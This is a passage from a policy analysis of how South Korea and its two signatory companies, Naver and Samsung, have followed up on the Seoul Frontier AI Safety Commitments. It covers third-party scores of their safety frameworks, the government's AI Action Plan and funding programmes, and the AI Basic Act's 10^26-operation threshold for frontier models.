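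Samsung has not made that comparison itself. It measures its framework against the Business Pledge. Samsung and five other Korean companies had reported their own progress on the pledge at an event in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter rule in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which it announced nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly met every component of the promise, and ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. It also graded all sixteen. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F, so at least four of the ten that fell short got a better grade than an F.

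The group's press release does not name Naver or Samsung, and no record of their individual grades has been found. Samsung was very probably among the ten, because a framework that leaves out severe risks could hardly have met every component. Naver's result is harder to infer. Naver had no clear thresholds, but the Midas Project found vague thresholds at all the companies, so vagueness alone cannot have been enough to fail a company.

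The Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had missed at least one component of the commitments by February. METR's index also includes ten of the sixteen, but it counts companies that had published safety policies. As of December 2025 it listed twelve such companies, and Samsung was not among them.

### What the raters found in Naver's framework

METR has also compared the twelve frameworks, checking each for nine common elements. Naver's had five: safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a policy on updates. It lacked capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and testing designed to bring out everything a model can do. Six companies' frameworks had all nine elements, Nvidia's also had five, and Cohere's had four. Only Naver's had nothing on protecting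 model weights.

Naver stood out for making loss of control one of its two named risks. xAI is the only other company for which METR lists the risk under that name, although several others cover related risks such as misaligned or self-replicating AI.

METR's comparison records only whether each element is present. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to measure how well each framework handles those elements. Their 65 criteria fall into four areas. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. Risk analysis means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. Each area counts for a quarter of the total score, but the criteria within it have different weights. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it addresses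 in an exemplary way, with five steps in between. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

| Area | Naver | Median of the twelve | Highest-scoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
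| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Only Cohere, with 8%, scored lower than Naver overall. Naver ranked higher in governance, where it came seventh, ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

### One criterion worked through

Naver got its best scores on criteria that give credit for a specific procedure, such as how often a company evaluates its models. Anthropic got 100% on that criterion because it set both a fixed interval and a trigger based on computing power. Microsoft, which promised a review at least every six months, got 75%. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less.

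Stelling and colleagues gave 90% to Naver's plan for reviews every three months, or earlier if performance rose sixfold. They note in their appendix that Naver had not defined "performance" or named the tasks it would use to measure it. Naver had also mentioned computing power only as a possible indicator, and they wanted it to tie the review schedule to the amount of computation used in development.

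A score of 90% sounds as if it should lift the total a good deal, but the weights show how little it does. The criterion is worth 25% of the marks for monitoring a model's capabilities. Those marks make up 40% of the wider monitoring group, which is half of risk treatment, which in turn is a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

The criterion carries 1.25% of the overall weight, so Naver's 90% adds about 1.1 percentage points to its total. Naver also scored 90% for giving the board or its risk committee the final decision, which adds about 2.3 points. The two short passages behind these scores account for roughly a third of Naver's total.

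Most of the other marks were 0% or 10%. Naver got 10% on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no indicator for loss of control and, for misuse, only a promise to determine whether a system could cause harm in special uses. Naver also got 10% on halting work, because it said it would delay deployment until it had reduced the risks but did not say how far, and named nothing that would stop development. METR had credited Naver with conditions for halting deployment based on the same rules. The two groups differ here mainly over how much detail a rule needs.

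Naver scored 0% on containment, which means preventing a model from being stolen or escaping. It also scored 0% on explaining its choice of risks, because it gave no reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, or AI that speeds up AI research.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from a proposal to adapt the risk management methods of industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. Those industries developed their methods over decades and learned from accidents, so a low score may show only that AI risk management is young. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and write that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they point out that a company that copied the best existing treatment of every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could do much better without inventing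 anything.

That reply works better for some criteria than for others. No company expressed its tolerance for risk as a severity multiplied by a probability, and the methods to do so for AI may not exist yet. But companies can use ordinary cybersecurity methods to protect model weights, so the youth of the field does not explain why Naver wrote nothing about security. Amazon described its security over nearly three pages and scored 74% on containment.

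Naver's position outside the leading group of developers does not fully explain its score either, since G42, an Emirati company also outside that group, came third with 24%. The comparison warrants caution, though. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. They also acknowledge that a company under less pressure to carry out its promises may find ambitious ones easier to publish.

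A more serious limit is that the scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct. Naver would get the same 90% for its evaluation schedule whether it held every quarterly review or none. The study can therefore underrate a careful company with thin paperwork and overrate one that ignores its own rules. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

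They also left out research papers, model cards and other company documents, partly because large companies publish more of them. Naver's blog posts about testing HyperCLOVA X therefore earned it no marks. They defend this by saying they chose practices that a company ought to document in public. This is a reasonable answer for the Seoul promises, since Clause VII commits companies to public reporting.

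One other group, the Future of Life Institute, has tried to assess companies' conduct more directly by surveying them. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) separates frameworks that a company says it has substantially implemented from those where the work is under way or its extent is unclear. The eight companies assessed include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the Commitments, but not Naver or Samsung.

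Graders also have to use judgement. In the SaferAI study, one researcher initially scored three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could disagree, and they published their reasons and any relevant quotations for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so readers can check them.

Naver's 90% for board oversight looks generous, even though Stelling and colleagues say their criteria test whether a process is present, not whether it is well designed. The score rests on a single line about who makes the final decision. OpenAI got the same mark with a board committee that can demand reports and a board that can reverse management's decisions.

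One of Naver's subtotals also does not seem to add up. For the indicators Naver uses to judge risk, the appendix lists scores of 10%, 0% and 0% and a subtotal of 15%, but the stated weights give a little under 5%. If this is an error, correcting it would lower Naver's total by about half a percentage point. That is small compared with the gap between Naver's 10% and the median of 18%, but it suggests that Naver's exact place between Magic, at 11%, and Cohere means little.

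The finding that Naver's framework is weak in the most important areas is more reliable than the ranking, because METR and SaferAI reached it using different methods. Both found that the framework has no usable thresholds, no security measures for model weights and no conditions for halting development.

### Ratings of a framework that Naver has since revised

All of Naver's scores are for its June 2024 framework. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote match *Our AI Safety Framework*, the English version of that text, and METR made its comparison seven months before Naver issued *AI Safety Framework 2.0*. METR's newer index, *Published company policies*, lists nine successive versions of Anthropic's policy, but no METR entry for Naver's version 2.0 has turned up, nor has a new score from SaferAI. It is therefore unclear whether either group would still count Naver's current document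 as a framework on severe risks.

SaferAI's method can capture this kind of change. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues rescored them. xAI had dropped a commitment to let outside testers examine its safeguards, and Google DeepMind had replaced three named oversight councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost marks, and neither had clearly justified the changes. Anthropic also weakened its policy in February 2026 by removing its unilateral commitments to pause, but it explained why at length. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a company is applying what it has learned or backing away from its commitments. Naver explained its new approach but did not publish such a log.

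Under the same criteria, Naver's version 2.0 would probably lose most of the 1.1 points for evaluation frequency, because it no longer sets an interval between evaluations. It would also likely lose some credit for its decision rules, because it no longer includes the cell forbidding deployment. It seems likely to keep the 2.3 points for giving the board the final say, which hasn't changed. Naver could gain a little credit for its full-time safety office and its promise of regular progress reports.

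## What the Korean government did to track and promote the promises

In November 2024, South Korea's science ministry had six Korean companies describe their progress on the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which its minister had announced on the summit's second day. The pledge is more general than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No record has turned up of a similar exercise for those commitments, or of any public comment by the ministry on the frameworks that Naver and Samsung published.

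### The Business Pledge

The AI Seoul Summit text of the Business Pledge has three parts, which follow the three goals of the Seoul Declaration. In the part on responsible development, companies commit to internal policies for finding and evaluating risks, feeding the results of their own tests back into development, and responding to safety incidents. They will also consider outside evaluations, including those by a safety institute in their home country, "where appropriate". In the part on innovation, they commit to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, to work with startups and to train people, for instance through internships. In the last part, they support wider access to computing power and promise services for socially vulnerable groups.

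A company can keep many of these promises by doing its normal business, but the Commitments involve steps that most companies would not otherwise take.

| | Business Pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Korean signatories | Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, SK Telecom | Samsung Electronics, Naver |
| Foreign signatories | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce; Cisco from August 2024 | Fourteen at the summit, four more by February 2025 |
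| Subject | AI in general, including investment, skills and access | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Thresholds | None | Clause II |
| Promise to halt | None | Clause IV |
| Document to publish | None | A safety framework, by the Paris summit |

Reporters covering the Commitments focused on the promise to halt. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* opened with companies agreeing to shut down their most advanced systems. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* was mainly about the Business Pledge, but its passage on the Commitments also highlighted the promise not to develop AI that humans cannot control. In the same article, Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, described the Business Pledge as "a voluntary commitment" to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits.

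The Business Pledge connects to the Commitments at one point, where its signatories "recognize" them, along with the Hiroshima code and a United Nations resolution, and say they will work towards responsible AI "in line with these initiatives". Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom therefore endorsed the Commitments indirectly, without signing them. The connection is weak because none of the four accepted a deadline or agreed to publish anything, but it gave MSIT a basis for asking them what developing AI in line with the Commitments would involve.

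Each host seems to have looked after the text it had announced. Lee presented the Business Pledge in person, alongside the companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*, on the Korean news portal Daum, credited both countries with securing the Commitments but took the details from a British government statement. This is slight evidence for a division of labour, though it fits what the two governments did afterwards.

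### The stocktaking of November 2024

MSIT held its AI Trustworthiness and Safety Conference at the War Memorial of Korea in Seoul on 26 November 2024. More than 200 people attended. The Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research described their risk management plans, technical research and internal governance. These topics match the Business Pledge's part on responsible development and overlap with Clauses V and VI of the Commitments, on research and accountability, which are among the easiest to satisfy.

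The newspaper's account does not mention the Commitments, thresholds, or when a company would stop work on a model. The six companies finished by promising to strengthen their efforts. No company report, slides or ministry assessment from the event has turned up, so outsiders can tell roughly what the companies spoke about, but not whether any had fallen short.

The omission is more surprising because Samsung's safety framework was due in eleven weeks and still unpublished, while Naver's had been public for five months. An official could have asked Samsung when its framework was coming, and possibly did so in private. If MSIT only ever asked about the Business Pledge, that would also help explain why Samsung still presents its framework as fulfilling that pledge.

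The British AI Safety Institute held its conference on the frameworks in the same month. The two hosts were reviewing different promises, although Samsung and Naver had made both sets.

In his keynote in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio argued that managing the risks of the most advanced models requires domestic laws and international agreements to be compatible, and he called for more government support for methods of quantifying those risks. Song Sang-hoon, a senior MSIT official, said by contrast that the ministry would encourage responsible development "based on private sector autonomy", while a new safety institute, which opened the next day, would prepare for the risks of advanced AI.

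At the conference, Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association presented what it had learned from a large public red-teaming challenge. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) intended to use the results to build a safety framework for generative AI. The association's list of harms consisted mostly of everyday ones, such as misinformation. A framework built on it would have been useful for chatbots but of limited help with the severe risks that ministers had described in May.

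No repeat of the conference has turned up for 2025 or 2026. The nearest later events dealt with other matters:

- In 2025 MSIT hosted a public seminar on AI ethics, which VentureSquare's *FortiTumaru Participates in the 2025 AI Ethics Open Seminar* described as a discussion of policy directions, with the coming AI Basic Act as a theme.
- In July 2026 MSIT met platform companies together with OpenAI and Anthropic. Edaily reported that the agenda covered changes in the price of AI models, service interruptions, and responsibility for data.

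At the second meeting, the ministry met with two signatories of the Commitments. The agenda was sensible for Korean firms that build products on foreign models, but it covered only their concerns as customers. Paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement extends to foreign models, so it would have justified a wider agenda.

The closest thing to a Korean review of the frameworks was a survey by researchers that the Software Policy & Research Institute, a state-backed body, published in October 2024. *책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* (장, 노 and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail the responsible AI policies of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Naver. It notes that Naver's schedule for reviewing frontier models resembles those at Anthropic and Google.

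Google tied its reviews to defined levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic would pause training if it lacked the safeguards for the next level. Naver had no equivalent to either arrangement. 장 and colleagues described both a few pages before they discussed Naver, but did not point out the difference. They explained that Microsoft's transparency report came out of voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, but they did not link Naver's framework, which they called a draft, to the promise Naver had made in Seoul.

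### Britain's list and Seoul's part in it

British tracking was more visible, though modest. The UK Government has updated its page for the Commitments only once since the summit, to add the later signatories, and the log does not show which of the original sixteen had kept their promise. Britain recorded who had signed but left checking compliance mostly to groups such as METR.

The organisers also added to the list of Business Pledge signatories on the summit's website. Cisco appears there with a joining date of 13 August 2024, almost three months after the summit. MSIT may well have made the addition, since it had announced the Pledge.

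It is unclear whether Seoul helped bring in the four later signatories of the Commitments. The British page does not credit South Korea. It is also not known whether Korean officials urged LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage, a Korean startup that develops language models, to sign. None of the three did. LG AI Research and SK Telecom had attended the summit, so both knew about the Commitments, and inviting them to sign would have taken their government little effort.

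LG AI Research's absence is notable because the company already reports on its own conduct. Its *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* introduces its third annual accountability report on AI ethics. In the 2025 edition, the company reviewed about 60 projects, found 219 potential risks and resolved about 82 per cent of them, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*. Neither Naver's nor Samsung's framework contains such figures, though LG's cover a different sort of risk. In the previous year's reviews, 46 per cent of the problems concerned data, such as copyright and sensitive information, according to slides by a policy lead at the company (김 2024, *글로벌 AI 규범의변화와대응*). The slides date from a week after LG reported on the Business Pledge at the MSIT conference, and they mention neither the Pledge nor the Commitments.

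### A new government and an older goal

Politics may explain some of the silence. Lee Jong-ho, who had made the promises at the summit, left the ministry in August 2024. On 3 December President Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly overturned it within hours and impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The Paris summit, which was the deadline for the frameworks, took place between his impeachment and his removal, when South Korea had only an acting president. Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed Yoon's removal and took office in June 2025.

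The martial law crisis is a fair excuse for inattention in the weeks around the deadline. But it cannot explain why MSIT reviewed the Business Pledge and apparently left out the Commitments at the November conference, which took place a week before martial law. Some work on AI policy also continued during the crisis, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December.

The new government also inherited the aim that now dominates Korean AI policy, to become one of the world's top three AI powers, from Yoon's government, which had adopted it before the summit. On 4 April 2024, MSIT announced that a new council of officials and business leaders would pursue that goal (smartcity.go.kr, 2024). When South Korea hosted the summit, it already wanted both to catch up with the leading developers and to see them regulated lightly and responsibly. The change since then is that catching up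 receives more money and political attention.

Lee's government raised the science minister to deputy prime minister and gave the post to Bae Kyung-hoon, who had run LG AI Research. In September 2025 the science ministry set up task forces for six core AI projects, which the law firm Shin & Kim listed in *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). The projects covered services for the public, scientific research, AI in government, the industrial and startup ecosystem, talent, and infrastructure. None was for safety, although the ministry could still work on safety outside them.

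The president listed his policy aims in a similar order when he presented his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to technology executives in San Francisco in July 2026. The first three aims were for South Korea to be a pillar of the AI supply chain, adopt AI faster than anyone else, and help to open markets around the world. The fourth was responsible AI. In that passage he mentioned the AI Basic Act and the practical use of safe and trustworthy systems, but spoke mostly about sharing the economic gains. He did not mention the AI Seoul Summit.

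Fear of losing access to foreign models has had the same effect. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reported that Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential AI council, had warned that export controls on the best American models could return at any time, citing the control Washington placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, found the same worry behind plans for a homegrown cybersecurity model. A government in this position is understandably reluctant to impose extra duties on its own developers, although asking them for a safety framework would be among the lighter ones.

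### What the AI Action Plan gives to frontier safety

The main statement of current policy is the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, which the presidential council and MSIT issued in February 2026 (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026). It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, 121 of them for MSIT, and sets a deadline before the end of 2026 for about four in five.

Frontier safety appears mostly in the plan's chapter on security. Several items are close to what ministers discussed in Seoul, even where the plan does not link them to those discussions.

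| Item in the plan | Who leads | Deadline | Nearest passage in the Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could cause | National Intelligence Service | None given | Paragraph 1.3, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Prevent AI agents from malfunctioning, misusing permissions or getting round policies | MSIT and the privacy regulator | End of 2026 | Paragraph 1.4, on evading human oversight |
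| Check homegrown AI models continuously | MSIT | End of 2026 | Paragraph 1.2, on managing risk |
| Red-team AI in the public sector for safety and privacy | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 | Paragraph 1.6, on safety testing |

The first item is the clearest sign that Korean officials still take severe risks seriously, but it is also one of the vaguest. The plan assigns the intelligence service to promote technology and international cooperation, with help from five other bodies, without specifying what they should produce. The continuous checks on Korean models could matter more in practice. But the plan lists them among measures against hacking and data leaks, so they may test whether someone can attack a model rather than what harm the model could do.

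All four items assign the work to the state. The Commitments relied on developers to set thresholds and publish frameworks, but none of these items does. This is defensible because an intelligence service knows more about chemical weapons than an internet company does. However, a state agency sees a new model late, and it is the developer who can decide not to train it.

The plan is far more definite about building powerful AI. MSIT is to secure at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train models, by the end of 2028, and to open a national "superintelligence" institute by the end of 2026. The institute would work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. The recommendation for it covers elite researchers, funding, independence and legislation, but does not mention safety research.

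The plan's summary does not name the Seoul Declaration, the Ministerial Statement or the Commitments. Its section on global work mentions AI summits only in general, as places where South Korea should promote its own agenda, and gives the lead role to an initiative in the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. On regulatory reform, the summary focuses on making personal data and copyrighted works easier to use for AI training. The full plan runs to more than 160 pages, so the Seoul texts may appear elsewhere in it.

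### The national foundation model project

MSIT had a direct way to spread the Commitments because it was paying companies to build advanced models. In June 2025, it launched a competition for a national AI foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build products. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading frontier models. A model that only just met this target would fall slightly short of the Commitments' definition of frontier AI, which requires a model to match the most advanced models in existence.

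By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Naver, one of the original five teams, was no longer competing. None of the three remaining companies has signed the Commitments, so the state was backing its most ambitious models at companies that had never promised a framework on severe risks.

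Whether the project itself required one is uncertain. The published marking scheme for the second round does not name safety as a separate item. 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, gave the division of the 100 points:

- 25 for an international index of model performance
- 15 for tests designed by a Korean state agency, the National Information Society Agency
- 35 for the judgement of experts
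- 25 for the judgement of users

The index combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. The test closest to safety measures how often a model makes up facts. The Korean agency's tests and the expert review may well have included safety questions, and the conditions for entry could also have included a safety requirement.

Even Motif Technologies, a startup eliminated from the national AI model project, could not see exactly how the judges had marked it. It came last overall despite scoring 47 on the international index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company asked MSIT to release the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and agreed to review the objection, but there were still only three teams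 in October. If the experts did give marks for managing severe risks, MSIT could easily have shown this by publishing the criteria.

The government will have a second chance from March 2027, when it plans to start a separate programme to build a true frontier model. This would run alongside the existing competition, which is due to choose two finalists in February. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, noted that officials had not yet explained how the two efforts would divide the work. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, put the state's stake at 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia processors and 0.8 trillion for training data. Those two items use up the whole sum, so any money for safety testing would have to come from the companies' matching funds or another budget.

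The state plans to invest this money as equity. It would then part-own a frontier developer and, if the developer signed the Commitments, also be its home government under them. A shareholder can insist on a safety framework much more easily than a ministry that relies on goodwill, but it also has a financial interest in the model's release. MSIT was due to announce the conditions for applicants in October 2026. Those conditions are the obvious place to require a framework, and whether they do is a better test of the government's intentions than its 2024 statements.

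### The argument over voluntary action

Korean officials have been open about preferring voluntary action. South Korea's summary of its *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* for the OECD (2025) begins with support for the private sector's "voluntary commitment to AI ethics and trust", then adds institutions, technology and public awareness. The strategy reflects the same thinking as Song's remark about private sector autonomy.

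Part of the case for this approach is that the risks depend on how AI is applied. Andrew Ng, the American computer scientist who spoke straight after the launch of the Business Pledge, told the audience that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology, because the same technology can go into a medical device or a political deepfake. The argument suits South Korea, whose companies mostly apply AI in products and whose own models trail the leading ones. It works less well for severe risks, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before anyone builds an application on it. This is why the Commitments start with the model.

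In his slides, 김 predicted that companies would keep regulating themselves to head off demands for legislation, and that passing a test run by an official safety institute could help them avoid liability if someone misused their AI. On this view, a government can get a fair amount of safety work without a law, as long as companies believe one might follow.

Critics of voluntary promises can accept all of that and draw the opposite conclusion. If companies behave well to avoid regulation, they have less reason to do so once a government makes clear that it prefers not to regulate. The Center for AI Safety made a related point about the profit motive when the companies signed, and Bengio said at MSIT's own conference that domestic law had to be part of the answer. Some Korean evidence also supports the critics. 장 and colleagues generally praised corporate efforts, but concluded that on fairness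 companies had guidelines and had taken too little practical action.

The disagreement matters less for tracking than it might seem, because a government can keep a promise voluntary and still ask in public whether a company has kept it. MSIT did this once for the Business Pledge, though it did not publish the answers. It could have done the same for the Commitments without new powers, and with two Korean signatories the task would have been small. The preference for voluntary action explains why the ministry did not compel Naver and Samsung to do more, but not why it left the checking to organisations in America and Europe.

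### What the silence can prove

Clause VII allows private reporting to a home government, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that MSIT never pressed Naver or Samsung. Official work can go unpublished for long periods. The state's safety institute, for example, had been testing AI models since it opened in November 2024 but kept the results private for more than a year and a half. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported that the institute decided only in June 2026 to release them gradually.

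The record suggests that South Korea did little to report publicly on which companies had kept their promises or to promote the Commitments to industry, though a ministry notice in Korean could have gone unnoticed. Both actions would have been public, so the lack of evidence for them is stronger grounds for doubt than the lack of evidence for private contact with Naver and Samsung. The National Assembly, which questions ministries every autumn, could find out about such contact by asking MSIT whether it ever requested the information that Clause VII allows companies to share.

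## How the AI Basic Act treats the most powerful models

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, turning some of what companies had promised in Seoul into legal duties. Article 32 requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science minister. It does not require them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, halt work on a dangerous model or publish a safety framework. No Korean model with published figures comes close to the computing power at which this duty starts, so for now it mainly concerns a few foreign developers. MSIT has put off nearly all enforcement until at least January 2027.

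### From nineteen bills to one law

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 with support from both main parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act merged nineteen bills, all from the Assembly's current term, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, which the law professor Kyoungjin Choi wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Shin & Kim count five bills from the ruling party of the time, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored by members of both sides.

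All nineteen bills came after the summit, but their timing may reflect the parliamentary calendar rather than the summit's influence. The current Assembly's term began on 30 May 2024, eight days after the summit closed. Korean bills lapse when a term ends, so anyone who still wanted an AI law had to file a new one. The previous Assembly had already been working on the subject. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* reproduces a bill from February 2023, fifteen months before the summit, that aimed at "safe and reliable" AI and the growth of the industry. It is unclear whether any bill from that period tied a safety duty to computing power.

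The Ministry of Science and ICT justified the number at the centre of Article 32 by pointing to foreign regulation. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the rules that put the Act into practice, cites an American standard of 10^26 operations, a Californian law with the same figure and the EU's lower figure of 10^25. President Biden had used 10^26 in an executive order in October 2023, seven months before the summit.

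The release does not mention the Seoul summit. No reference to the Seoul Declaration, the Ministerial Statement or the Commitments has turned up in the legislative record, though committee debates may contain one. Article 32 resembles Clause I of the Commitments, on assessing risk throughout a model's life, but that idea was common by 2024. The law omits the Commitments' more distinctive promises, on thresholds and halting. The summit may have added urgency to a law that South Korea was already trying to pass, but there is little sign it shaped the part on powerful models.

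### Which models the duty covers

Article 32 applies to AI trained with computing power above a threshold, which the Assembly left the government to set by decree. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) confirms that Article 24 of the final decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The figure is the total for all of training, although some accounts mistakenly give it as a speed per second.

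The decree also adds two conditions. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, lists all three in a filing to MSIT, and a model must meet every one:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Later in the same filing, BSA writes that any AI above the computing threshold is covered, which conflicts with its own list of criteria. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters, also lists advanced technology and broad impact as criteria alongside computing power.

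The extra conditions give companies two ways to avoid the law's requirements. The second condition, like the definition of frontier AI in the Commitments, relies on a standard that changes over time. The third is slightly circular, because a company has to know whether its model poses a widespread risk before it can tell whether the law requires it to assess that risk.

The computing threshold also differs from the thresholds in Clause II because it only determines which models a developer must assess. A developer could therefore comply fully with Article 32 without deciding how much risk is intolerable.

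### The separate rules for high-impact uses

Most public argument about the Act has concerned another category, "high-impact AI", which depends on what people use a system for. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists areas that include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport and the marking of schoolwork. A small model that screens job applicants can therefore be high-impact, while a huge general-purpose chatbot may not be. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both categories and face both sets of rules.

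Operators of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain the AI's results as far as they can, protect users and assign people to supervise it. They must keep the records for five years. They must also post the main parts of their plans and the supervisors' names and contact details on their website or premises, leaving out trade secrets.

Article 32 has no equivalent duty to publish. A company with a covered frontier model sends its results to the minister but does not have to publish them. South Korea therefore requires more openness about a loan-screening tool than about a model that might help someone build a weapon. Naver's 2026 framework, which borrowed the Act's high-impact category, followed the part of the law that requires public documents.

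The high-impact rules may also reach very few services at first. On the day the Act took effect, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported the government's view that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, though highly automated vehicles might later. The headline's claim to be first is doubtful for powerful models, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations had applied since August 2025.

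### Working out the computing power

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, that uses all its parameters for every token:

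6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is about a quarter of the Korean threshold of 10^26 operations, but more than twice the EU's. The developer would need to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have published the figures needed for the calculation for some of their models. Two of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the calculation counts only those.

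| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
| LG's EXAONE 3.5, largest version | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2% |
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 33 billion, of 519 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion, of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |

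SK Telecom built A.X K1 for the national foundation model project. Even if the calculation used all 519 billion parameters, which would greatly overstate the computation involved, the result would be 3.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. We found no comparable figures for Naver's or Samsung's largest models. Either company would be covered only if it had used around fifty times as much computing power as SK Telecom.

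The models most likely to exceed the compute threshold are the recent flagships of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Most of these developers don't publish parameter or training-token counts, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. In September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily, MSIT believed that no model in South Korea or abroad yet met the standard but expected some to do so soon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The ministry may have been waiting for confirmed figures, but if the estimate is even roughly right, its statement was already out of date.

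Article 32 could soon cover a Korean developer. The state plans to buy 10,000 Nvidia processors for the frontier programme that starts in 2027. If each one sustained 10^15 useful operations per second, together they would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Article 32 would probably apply to a model trained on that scale by the developer that wins the contract.

The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run, but developers now do a good deal of further training afterwards. According to BSA, MSIT's draft notice of August 2026 counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a trained model. A company may leave out work that made no "substantial contribution" to what the model can do. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the drafts from September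 2025, describes three permitted ways of measuring computation: theoretical estimates like the one above, statistical estimates and hardware records. The hardware records would be the hardest to dispute, but only the developer has them.

### What a covered developer must do

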